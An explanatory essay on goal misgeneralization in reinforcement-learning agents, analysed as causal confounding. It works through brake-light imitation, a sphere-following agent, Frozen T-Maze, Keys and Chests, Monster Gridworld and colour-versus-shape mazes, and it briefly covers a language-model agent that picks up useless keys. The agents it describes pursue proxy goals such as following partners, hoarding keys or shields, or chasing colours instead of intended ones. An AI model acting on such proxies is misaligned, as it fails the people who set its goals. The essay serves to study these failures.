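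An invented example shows why the recordings don't reveal this. Suppose that in 1,000 frames the driver stops five times and brakes for 20 frames each time. The light is on whenever the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it ends, so it is right in 990 frames. But a car that follows this rule never starts to brake, because its light comes on only after it has braked.

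The general graph that de Haan and colleagues draw comes to this when applied to the car:

light ← previous moment → pedestrian in the road → braking

A moment earlier, the pedestrian was already in the road and the driver was already braking, which switched on the light. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous scene and the driver's previous action together as the confounder. Their graph has the same four-variable structure as the confounding model, with the driver's action in place of the reward. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) models the same example with the hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

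De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs. In the Atari games, they printed it as a small number on the screen. The imitators with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance, or never reached it. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input predicted the expert's actions in new recordings better than the one without it, but played worse. So the shortcut fit the recordings better, whereas under mere underspecification the two solutions would fit equally well. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a network that saw the car's recent path predicted the driver better but had more collisions, 6.5 on average against 3.4, although both figures varied a lot.

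### Choosing among graphs by trying them

To correct the error, de Haan and colleagues search for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. Each of n inputs may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. They train one network on the recordings, switching off random subsets of the inputs and giving the network a list of which ones are off. The network can then act according to any of the graphs. When the input for the light is off, for example, the network has to use the pedestrian.

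The researchers then choose a graph in one of two ways. In the first, the network acts for an episode using one graph, and the researchers record the total reward. A linear regression then scores each input by how much including it raises the reward, and later episodes include high-scoring inputs more often. In the second, the researchers find the situations where the graphs lead to the most different actions, ask the expert what to do in them, and favour the graphs whose actions match the expert's answers.

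On two control tasks, both versions identified the correct causes. Within tens of episodes, the version that acts in the environment performed nearly as well as an imitator without the extra input. It also helped in all three Atari games, where asking the expert did not. The method assumes that causes and irrelevant factors occupy separate inputs. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one task, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither rewards nor expert queries. It intervenes on the system's initial state and uses the results to decide which variables to hide from the imitator.

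An imitator needs such help because the expert chose every action in its training data. A reinforcement learner chooses its own actions and observes the resulting rewards. The trial episodes of de Haan and colleagues let an imitator do the same. The sphere agent did this throughout its training and still kept its proxy.

The expert's path, unlike the brake light, does not depend on the agent, so a policy of following it succeeds in every training episode. A policy that waits for the brake light fails as soon as it drives, because the light depends on the learner's own braking, and the low reward reveals the failure. The agent cannot make the expert take a wrong order, but the designers can. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with noisy experts and with experts that have other objectives. They hypothesize that such an agent would learn whom to copy and when to explore alone.

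### Is following a goal or a method?

Shah and colleagues describe the agent's misgeneralized goal as imitating the demonstration. But one could also say that the agent still pursues points and follows the partner because, as far as it can tell, partners know the order. On that reading, following is a way to get points, and the agent's error is something like a false belief.

The history of training supports the second reading. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents learned to follow because it earned points, and in the simplest game they stopped depending on the bot when they found something better. Borsa and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a student can solve the local problem of following and leave the overall planning to the expert. When they gradually withdrew the expert during training, their agent learned to solve the maze alone.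 In all these cases, however, training was still changing the network. They show that training preserves following only while it earns reward, but the finished network might still follow for its own sake.

The agent kept following its partner despite penalties, which seems to favour the first reading, since a person who used the partner as a guide would soon look for another. This is weak evidence, because nothing in training connected penalties with unreliable partners. An agent that cared only about points, but had never had reason to doubt a partner, would also keep following.

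The agent continues around the spheres alone after its partner disappears, which rules out the simple goal of staying close to the partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether it remembers a route through the landscape or an order of spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the partner disappears while keeping their order the same. If the agent then walked to where the spheres had been, it would be hard to maintain that it was after points. If it visited the spheres in their new places, it might or might not be after points.

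Under the definition of Shah and colleagues, this counts as goal misgeneralization or not regardless of whether following is a method or a goal, since they ask only which goals the behaviour fits. The distinction matters more for the confounding model. If following is a method, the agent is in effect wrong about which spheres give reward, and confounding by the hidden order describes its mistake exactly. It should then change its behaviour once it can work out the correct order. If following is a goal, confounding may explain how training produced it, but learning the correct order would not remove it. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant of this second kind, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that keeps booking restaurants although it knows that its user would now prefer a video call. We can't tell from the anti-expert experiment whether the sphere agent is like this, because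 the agent never showed that it knew the correct order.

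## Frozen T-Maze: the agent's own policy as the confounder

In CoinRun and the sphere game, the designers wrote the rules that tied the proxy to the goal. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe correlations that an agent produces itself by settling into one way of solving a task. They call this policy confounding.

Their main example is a small maze called Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or a purple signal. It then has to walk to the right, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. Reaching the goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its network receives a stack of past observations long enough to still include the signal at the end of the walk.

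An agent that wanders around the maze needs the signal to choose a goal, but one that has learned the shortest routes can do without it after the first move. It goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, and the two routes do not overlap, so an agent on the upper route must have seen green. Continuing along the current route therefore earns exactly as much reward as going to the goal that matches the signal.

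After training agents with PPO, the algorithm used in CoinRun, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. After slipping, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. The signal and the rewards worked as before, and an agent could have walked the same detour on the original floor.

### One extra arrow

For this case the original paper does contain causal graphs, one for an agent that acts at random and one for an agent that follows the optimal policy. Cut down to the arrows that matter here, the graph for random actions is:

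- first action → later locations → final location
- final location → reward ← signal

The optimal policy adds an arrow:

- signal → first action

With random actions, the signal and the final location are independent, and predicting the reward requires both. Under the optimal policy the final location is enough, because of the path

final location ← later locations ← first action ← signal → reward.

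Statisticians call this a backdoor path because it begins with an arrow into the supposed cause. The path from shorts through sunshine to ice cream is also a backdoor path.

Suau and colleagues write that policies act as confounders. This is a little loose if a confounder is a common cause, because a policy that has stopped changing is a constant, and a constant can't make two variables correlate. The common cause is the signal, which differs from episode to episode and affects both location and reward. The policy is the rule by which the signal affects the location, much like the coin-placement rule in CoinRun.

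They also call the correlation between location and correct goal spurious, but it isn't spurious in the statistical sense, because the signal affects where the agent goes. The misleading correlation is between location and reward, and part of it comes through the signal.

This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's argument, since the first move is unconfounded given the signal. Confounding arises later, when the policy uses the location that resulted from the first move and ignores the signal that prompted it. The agent is then like the football coach, who saw the shots without knowing about the injuries, except that the agent is observing the result of its own action.

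### Merging states

The state in this maze is the agent's whole history of locations, actions and signals. A state representation keeps some of these variables and drops the others, so states that differ only in the dropped variables are merged. Suau and colleagues call a representation Markov if, for every action, the variables it keeps determine the reward and the probabilities of their own next values. The smallest Markov representation of the maze consists of the signal and the current location.

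They then relax the requirement to cover only the states a given policy π visits. Under the optimal policy, location alone meets this weaker requirement from the second step on. A policy of never moving needs no variables, because the agent stays in the same place and gets the same reward every time.

The definition of policy confounding compares the states that the policy visits with all the states that the representation merges. A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state s and action a,

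R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the probabilities of the next representation differ in the same way. On the left is the reward in the merged states that the policy visits. On the right is the reward under an intervention on the representation, where all the states that share its values count, visited or not.

Suppose the representation contains only the agent's location, and the agent is at the green goal. Under the optimal policy, an agent there has always seen the green signal, so the observed reward is +1. If someone places the agent there instead, it may have seen either signal, so Suau and colleagues give the reward under this intervention as ±1.

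They prove that whenever a policy makes it possible to drop a variable from the smallest Markov representation, the policy confounds what remains. If it did not, reward and transitions would be the same across all the merged states. The reduced representation would then be Markov, and the original would not have been the smallest. A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. In another of their examples, the agent always starts in the same cell and takes the same route, so it can choose every action from the time step alone.

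### What does the intervention yield?

"±1" is an odd result for an intervention. In the shorts example the intervention gave a single probability, because sunny and cloudy days had known frequencies. To get a single expected reward at the green goal, we need to know how often an agent there has seen each signal. If a share q of them saw purple, the expected reward is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q.

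| Agents at the green goal | q | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the optimal policy, no ice | 0 | +1 |
| Put there regardless of the signal, both signals equally common | ½ | 0 |
| Go by location alone and slip in every episode | 1 | −1 |

With the weights in the first row, the two sides of the definition are equal and the confounding disappears.

*An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) makes these weights explicit. It defines the reward of a merged state as a weighted average of its members' rewards, with any weights that sum to 1. When an agent collects its own data, the weights depend on how often it acted from each member, so its policy can determine the reward it observes for the merged state. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent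 that always moves right along a chain of cells. The agent gives no weight to the first two positions and observes a reward of zero everywhere.

In the T-Maze graph, setting the final location removes the arrow into it but doesn't affect the signal, so it is natural to weight the two signals by their frequencies. If they are equally common, the average reward under the intervention is 0.

The choice is harder in Key2Door, another grid world in *Bad Habits*, where the agent has to collect a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the end. If somebody moves the agent next to the door, it will have the key only if they moved it after it reached the key, and "set the location" doesn't specify when the move happens.

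Epidemiologists have had this problem with total cholesterol. As *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts, some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total combines two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects, and a diet can raise the total through either. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) makes the general point that an exposure has no single quantitative effect if people can change it in several ways with different effects.

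The proof in *Bad Habits* avoids the weights by requiring every merged state to give the same reward. Read this way, the definition is exact, but it only determines whether a representation is confounded, not how badly. A representation that fails in one unvisited state out of a million counts as confounded, just like one that fails in half of them. How much the failure matters depends on how often the agent reaches those states in deployment.

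### Forgetting on the way to a perfect score

Suau and colleagues ran experiments in three grid worlds. Frozen T-Maze and Key2Door both require memory. In this version of Key2Door, the current observation doesn't show whether the agent has the key. During training the agent always starts near the key, so by the third cell it can act as if it has the key. In the test it starts in the second-to-last cell, without the key.

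The third world, Diversion, requires no memory. The agent sees its column and row, and its best route stays in the top row. It can therefore ignore which row it is in until a diversion sign in the test forces it into the bottom row.

They compared PPO, which trains only on episodes from the current policy, with DQN, which learns to predict the value of each action and trains on samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. They averaged the results over 10 random seeds. In all three worlds, PPO's score in the test version rose with its training score, then fell once the agent committed to one route. DQN stayed optimal in both versions long after it had converged.

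DQN's test performance in the T-Maze depended on the size of its buffer. With 100,000 stored experiences, DQN still trained on episodes from its early, poor policies, in which location and signal did not always match. With 10,000, those episodes had dropped out of the buffer, and test performance also declined. This fits the theory closely, because the algorithm and the maze were the same in both runs and only the age of the data differed.

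Random actions can serve the same purpose as the old episodes. DQN normally reduced its share of random actions to zero after 20,000 steps. When the researchers kept it at 10%, the agent with the small buffer could still cope with the ice. When they replaced PPO's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time, its test performance in the T-Maze no longer fell. Random actions also helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

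A later calculation by Suau for a slightly different Key2Door suggests why. An agent that takes the best action only 80% of the time still has the key on 99.7% of its visits to the cell next to the door. Noise rarely brings the agent to the door without the key, because the agent would have to miss a key close to its starting point and then travel the whole corridor.

More exploration can also cause a problem that may not show up in these small worlds. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) points out that an exploring agent often takes actions that its policy would not, so its value estimates for the extra states are likely to be inaccurate. Training on those estimates can break one spurious correlation but make the network learn new ones to fit the wrong values.

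To check that the agents ignored the signal, Suau and colleagues intervened on the trained T-Maze network's input. They gave it the same stack of observations twice, once with the signal changed from green to purple, and measured how much the action probabilities differed. After 10,000 steps of training, changing the signal strongly affected the action probabilities in the top right cell, where the agent is about to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps the effect there had vanished, while the effect at the start had grown. The agent thus learned to use the signal at the end of the maze and then to ignore it there.

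The paper makes no claim about how common this is in realistic settings, but it cites earlier reports of agents that used a game's timer or background clouds to choose their actions.

### Scoring actions by their advantage

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, identifies a detail of the training algorithm that reduces the problem. Algorithms like PPO adjust an action's probability using a score, which can be either the Q-value or the advantage. The Q-value is the total reward expected after taking the action in that state. The advantage is the Q-value minus the average value of all the states that share the representation, weighted by how often the policy visits them.

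Suau proves that the advantage of a state-action pair is the difference between its Q-value and the average Q-value of the other pairs with the same representation, multiplied by the probability that one of those other pairs occurs instead. This makes the advantage smaller for more common pairs.

He works this out for an agent next to the door in Key2Door whose representation contains only its location. Moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy. The advantages change as the policy improves:

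| Probability of the best action | Has the key at this cell | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, the agent has the key and moves right on 0.832 × 0.5 = 41.6% of its visits. The other pairs have an average Q-value of about 0.477, so the advantage is (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477), or 0.305.

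When training uses Q-values, every visit with the key pushes the agent to the right at full strength. If the agent moves right without the key, the score is zero, so that visit does nothing to correct the push. When training uses advantages, the common visits with the key push the agent right only weakly, and the rare visits without it push hard the other way. Q-values and advantages give the same update when averaged over unlimited data, but real training uses small batches, and a batch may contain only visits with the key.

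Again with 10 seeds and the same three worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in training and in the test, while those trained on Q-values did badly in the test. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm of the same family, gave similar results. When Suau flipped the signal in the T-Maze, the network trained on advantages responded to it throughout the maze, while the one trained on Q-values responded little except at the start.

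PPO uses advantages by default, yet it had failed in the earlier paper. Suau hypothesises that this is because most PPO implementations normalise the advantages in each batch, which removes the scaling. He tested this by turning normalisation on and off, and in Key2Door the agents with normalisation failed the test. Larger batches, the obvious alternative, helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

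The mechanism may be less direct than the theorem suggests. By the last row of the table, the agent hardly ever arrives without the key, so the large negative advantage rarely affects the updates. The tiny advantage in the common case may matter more, because it nearly stops the updates before they can overwrite what the network learned while its behaviour was still varied. The agents trained on Q-values also settled on one route per signal, while those trained on advantages kept using several of the shortest routes through the T-Maze, so their location may never have become a perfect stand-in for the signal.

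Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments, and says that using advantages doesn't guarantee a causal representation. No scoring rule could have made up for the lack of overlap in CoinRun.

### Who made the correlation?

Suau and colleagues distinguish their cases from those of Langosco and colleagues by the source of the correlation. They argue that in CoinRun and the cheese maze, the designers deliberately introduced features that correlate with the objective, whereas in the T-Maze the agent helps create the correlation. They say the agent lacks out-of-trajectory generalization, the ability to cope with other routes through the same environment.

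Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine. One day the corridor is blocked, so it goes through the printer room and comes back with copies.

Overlap is a better basis for the distinction than the designers' intentions. No policy can find a CoinRun training level in which the coin lies away from the wall. In the T-Maze, an agent that acts at random meets every combination of signal and goal. The PPO agents met them all early in training and stopped doing so because they became good at the task. The confounding model's fourth claim, that the defect lies in the training data, is therefore true here only of the later data, and not of the environment itself.

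The ice is also a change to the environment, so a selection diagram would need an arrow from S to the agent's location. But the ice only forces the agent onto a route that was always possible. An experimenter could do the same without changing the maze by taking over the controls for two steps.

Language-model agents that keep written notes on past tasks may be prone to a similar loop. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) argues that when such an agent acts on a spurious pattern, it records the action in its memory and can later treat that record as evidence for acting on the pattern again.

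### A wrong goal or a lost memory

Suppose an agent sees green, slips on the ice and walks to the purple goal. We could say that it has acquired a proxy goal, such as "reach the end of whichever route I am on", or that it still wants the matching goal but has lost track of which one that is. Suau and colleagues avoid choosing between these descriptions by speaking of habits.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) give some support to the memory description in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, which studies how an agent's surroundings can serve as memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came before it. A folded page corner, for instance, shows a reader where she stopped. In one experiment, agents had to find a goal in a grid. A simple learner with 16 weights per action earned more reward with the shortest path visible than one with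 64 weights per action and no visible path. The agents had no instruction to use the path as memory.

Location in the T-Maze works the same way, as long as the agent keeps to its two routes. Being on the upper route in effect tells the agent that the signal was green, and the ice switches which signal each route indicates. On this account, the agent still has the same goal but is misinformed about the signal.

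The experiment with the flipped signal complicates this. When the network chose a goal, its input still contained the original signal and the earlier locations, which would have revealed the slip, but the policy had stopped using them. The sphere agent's input, by contrast, never contained the correct order directly. We would doubt that a person wanted to be right if they read the right answer and still walked the other way every time. That inference is weaker for this network, because training had given it no incentive to keep using the information.

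Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that a little tuning be enough to restore the intended goal. That seems likely here, since the network had already learned to use the signal by 10,000 steps, but *Bad Habits* reports no such tuning.

A more direct test would be to show the signal again after the ice. If the agent then turned towards the matching goal, that would be strong evidence that it was pursuing the goal the signal indicates. If it ignored the signal, we would learn less, because the signal appeared only at the start during training, and the network may never have learned to respond to it anywhere else.

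## Keys, chests and shields: proxies that do cause reward

The wall in CoinRun and the partner's path in the sphere game predicted reward without causing it, as the second claim of the confounding model requires. But in Keys and Chests, another maze game that Langosco and colleagues adapted from Procgen, the agent pursued keys, which did cause reward in training.

An agent that walks onto a key picks it up. If it walks onto a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the agent loses one key and earns a reward, which it can't earn any other way. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

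At test time, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The game displays the agent's keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its proxy goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

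A detour to a useless key barely reduces the agent's discounted reward, since at a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a chest opened 50 steps later is worth only about 5% less. The average reward was still much lower at test than in training. Part of that drop may come from the levels, because the number of chests limits how much reward any agent can get. The order in which the agent collected things and its attempts to reach the pictures are better evidence of a proxy goal than the drop in reward.

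### What one more key is worth

This causal graph is again a reconstruction from the rules:

- keys collected → chests opened ← chests in the level
- chests opened → reward

Given enough time, an agent can open one chest per key until either the keys or the chests run out. If each chest pays 1 point,

attainable reward = min(keys, chests).

The invented numbers below keep the experiment's ratios.

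| | Keys | Chests | Attainable reward | With one more key | With one more chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Test | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Adding a key to a level raises the attainable reward by one point in training but not at test. This is an intervention on the proxy, and unlike moving the wall in a finished CoinRun level, it changes the reward in training. We therefore don't need a common cause to explain why keys and reward are correlated there.

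The ratio of chests to keys is an effect modifier, as the coin's position was for running to the end of a CoinRun level. It isn't a confounder, which would have made keys look more or less valuable than they were. An agent that concluded from training that each key is worth a chest was right about those levels. The ratio also never varied in training, so it couldn't have caused any correlation there.

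The number of chests would be a confounder in a data set that mixed the two kinds of level. Suppose half the levels have three keys and six chests, and half have six keys and three chests. The attainable reward is 3 in all of them, so an analyst who compared levels by their number of keys would conclude that keys make no difference. But if every level had its number of keys set to six, the attainable reward would be 6 in half the levels and 3 in the other half, or 4.5 on average. With three keys everywhere, it would be 3, so the analyst would have missed an average effect of 1.5 points. Langosco and colleagues' agent trained on only one kind of level, so it never faced this problem.

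The agent did face a lack of overlap. Opening a chest uses up one key and one chest, so a training level that starts with three more chests than keys keeps that difference until the end. There is always a chest for every key, so "collect every key" and "collect a key only if there is a chest for it" lead to the same behavior throughout training.

### Shields after the last monster

Shah and colleagues built a game with a similar structure, called Monster Gridworld. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It sees the whole grid and the number of shields it holds, up to ten. An apple earns 1 point. Monsters chase the agent, and it loses a point if one collides with it, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Running away doesn't work for long, because each turn a monster has a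 20% chance of moving twice. In one episode they illustrate, the agent loses four points in three steps before it picks up a shield and destroys a monster.

Shields give no reward by themselves, but they prevent losses while monsters remain. The best policy is to focus on shields until the monsters are gone, and then on apples.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. They used ten random seeds for each length and left out the best and the worst. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but trained agents have often destroyed them all later in the episode. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Over the whole episode, they gathered more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. Training on 100 steps was enough to avoid this. Once the monsters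 were gone, the agents trained on 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at about the same rate as a randomly moving agent.

The number of monsters modifies the effect of a shield, much as the number of chests modifies the effect of a key. But in this game the test kept the same level generator and rules as training. The episode was just longer, and the agent reached an unfamiliar situation through its own success against the monsters.

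The number of monsters could also be a confounder here, but it would lead to the opposite of the agent's mistake, which was to overrate shields. An agent that goes for shields mainly when monsters are around will tend to collect shields while it is losing points. Someone who could see the shields and the score but, unlike the agent, could not see the monsters would therefore underrate shields.

### Learning the true cause of reward

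Langosco and colleagues suggested learning the true cause of reward as a remedy. This would help in CoinRun, because a learner that kept only the causes of reward would discard the wall. But the learner would still keep keys and shields, which do cause reward.

If we hold the number of opened chests fixed and add a key, the reward stays the same, so keys affect reward only through chests. An agent that learned only the direct causes of reward would therefore describe the reward correctly. But the agent also needs a policy, and that policy has to value keys as a means of opening chests, because an agent that ignored keys would never open one.

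PPO does little to distinguish these two kinds of value. Its value function can reinforce picking up a key before the agent has opened any chest, just as it could reinforce bringing the CoinRun wall into view. The resulting policy picks up keys without necessarily representing that they are useful for opening chests.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a related confusion in methods for inferring a person's goals. Someone may eat vegetables only as a means to good health, and the paper argues that common methods fail to separate such means from ends. It constructs a simple environment where this failure leads to highly undesirable outcomes, even though it might seem harmless or useful to give the agent credit for progress a human would welcome. The learned reward is itself wrong in that setting, whereas the reward in Keys and Chests was correct, so if the agent there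 treated keys as an end, the confusion arose in the policy.

To exclude this proxy, an agent would need to represent why keys matter. For example, it could predict that another key is worth a point if it holds fewer keys than there are chests left to open, and nothing otherwise. An agent acting on this prediction would stop collecting keys at the right moment in both kinds of level.

### The ratio in a full causal model

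A defender of the causal explanation can reply that a full causal model would include the rule that the number of opened chests depends on both keys and chests. On this view, the agent's causal model was incomplete, so its failure was still a causal error.

The reply is stronger here than for CoinRun, where no amount of training data could show what happens when the coin and the wall are apart. In Keys and Chests, the agent saw every rule at work during training. Each opening used up a key and a chest, and nothing else earned reward. A learner could infer from these facts that a surplus key is useless, even if it had never seen one. Shah and colleagues likewise note that the agent in their game was rewarded for apples and never for shields, so training did contain the information needed to distinguish the two goals.

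Still, accepting this reply means dropping the confounding model's second claim, that the agent relied on something merely correlated with reward. What remains is the much weaker hypothesis that the agent misjudged when a real cause would work. It is hard to see what could count against this hypothesis, since one can describe almost any failure in a new environment as a missing effect modifier.

Training also gave the network no incentive to learn the full model, because when chests always outnumber keys, an agent that tracks the ratio gets no more reward than one that doesn't. Some theorems show that an agent must learn a causal model to do well across a wide enough range of changed environments, but this agent trained on a single ratio.

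Even some variety may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the game, where most training levels had three keys and ten chests and the rest had ten keys and three chests. With ordinary training, the agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were of the second kind. This makes sense because rare levels contribute little to average reward. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so if only 1% of levels have surplus keys, even an agent that earned nothing in them would lose just 1% of its average reward.

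Knowing what keys are for may not stop a model from collecting useless ones either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on small mazes described in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed but the key was left, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs in that maze, against 75.5% without the key, but with only about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance.

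Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, the model had the same kind of proxy as the maze agent, since keys do bring progress in games with locked doors. The model had used a key correctly whenever there was a door, so ignorance of how keys work probably doesn't explain its detours.

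### Were keys just a denser signal?

Langosco and colleagues explain the keys differently. In their account, collecting keys is a denser goal than opening chests, so it gives the agent something to aim at more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

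This explanation is compatible with effect modification. The ratio explains why collecting keys worked in training and failed at test, while density might explain why the network learned to collect them.

But keys may not have been much denser. In a training level with three keys and six chests, an agent can pick up three keys and open three chests, so a successful episode contains as many key pickups as chest openings. The agent does collect keys first, though, and an untrained agent wandering around will pick up some keys it never uses, so the difference in density is probably largest early in training.

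Scarcity could explain the same behaviour. In the training levels, the number of keys limited the reward, and chests were so common that the agent could concentrate on finding keys. Training an agent on levels with many keys and few chests can separate the two explanations, because keys are then an even denser signal but chests limit the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained some agents only on such levels and treat the reward those agents earned as the best one can expect there. So density doesn't seem to produce the proxy when training works against it, though it may still favour the proxy when both goals fit the training levels.

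Density explains the shields less well, since an apple gives reward immediately and a shield never does. The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* proposes simplicity instead. It lists several goals that might have worked about equally well in the short episodes, including "collect shields and apples", "collect shields while monsters exist, and otherwise apples" and "collect exactly five shields, then apples". The first is the simplest. The post argues that a simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more settings of the network produce it and training is more likely to find one of them. This is presented as an intuition, without experiments, and a commenter suspects that the order in which the network learns things matters more.

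Simplicity also doesn't easily explain the behavior of the agent trained on short episodes. Shah and colleagues place it somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters remain. Monsters were almost always present during its training, and the few moments without them may have partly taught it to stop preferring shields once the monsters are gone.

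## The yellow line and the red line: whether the intended goal is a variable

The designers of Keys and Chests wanted the agent to open chests, and the game rewarded it for doing so. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the intended goal is less clear. The agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which the game placed at random in every maze. For the test, the researchers replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random so that location gave the agent no help. The gem shared only its colour with the old goal, and the red line only its shape.

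The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. Langosco and colleagues count this result as goal misgeneralization if the designers meant the agent to collect lines and not gems. Nothing in the training reflects that intention, and the same agent would have generalised well if the designers had wanted yellow things.

The first claim of the confounding model is that the intended goal is a variable in the causal graph of the training environment. This maze is a good test of the claim because the intended goal can change while the environment stays the same.

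### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the result and found a flaw in the test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this completely erased the line in about half of them, but the gem in only about 20%. So in many of the test mazes the agent couldn't see the red line, and may not have been choosing colour over shape.

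They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and changed only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test levels. A competent agent accidentally steps on the object it isn't seeking about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

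Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. When the test used a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Judging by their behaviour, agents with the same training procedure and the same skill had different goals because of the random seed alone.

A computer stores an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either of those channels. To explain the agents' behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek hypothesise that each agent arbitrarily comes to rely mainly on one channel. The table shows what this predicts for a black background, assuming an agent goes to the object with the familiar shape if it can see both.

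| Channel the agent relies on | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Sees both, goes to the line | Sees only the gem |
| Red | Sees only the gem | Sees both, goes to the line |

An agent that looks for a diagonal in the green channel would seem to prefer shape in one test and colour in the other, even though it does the same thing in both. There may then be no good answer to whether it wants yellow things or lines.

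The evidence for this explanation is decent but incomplete. In the original mazes, textured backgrounds fill the channels unevenly, which might be why red and green lines gave different results. With a black background, the results were much more alike. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between those two lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, but explained only a little over half of the variation (R² = 0.56).

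Another result doesn't fit. About half of the agents trained to reach a red line chose a red gem over a yellow line. On a black background, a red line is visible only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks the same, so the agents should have preferred the yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this.

More recently, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object such as a red cross, then had them choose between pairs of objects, some with new colours and shapes. The agents tended to follow the shape of their training goal rather than its colour. The objects and image sizes differed from those in the earlier studies, so it is hard to say what reversed the preference, but the 89% figure can't be a general fact about how such agents learn.

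Brown and Young also gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects that training had never required them to compare. This makes it more natural to say that the agents had goals, but it doesn't help to find the designers' goal in the training environment.

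### What earns the reward

The causal graph below is a reconstruction from the published descriptions of the maze, not from its code:

- goal object's position → yellow patch's location
- goal object's position → diagonal's location
- goal object's position → contact ← agent's position
- contact → reward

The program has to record which object is the goal, presumably with an internal identifier that has neither a colour nor a shape. The experiments are consistent with this. The maze comes from the cheese game, with a yellow line in place of the cheese, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek made versions of the line and the gem in eight colours. They also tested an agent with an invisible object, and the program still registered when the agent stepped on it.

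If the graph is right, someone could paint the goal object red in the middle of a training level, or swap the picture of the line for a picture of a gem, and the agent would still earn 10 for touching it. Touching a second yellow line added as decoration would earn nothing. Colour and shape are just how the goal object looks, and neither causes the reward.

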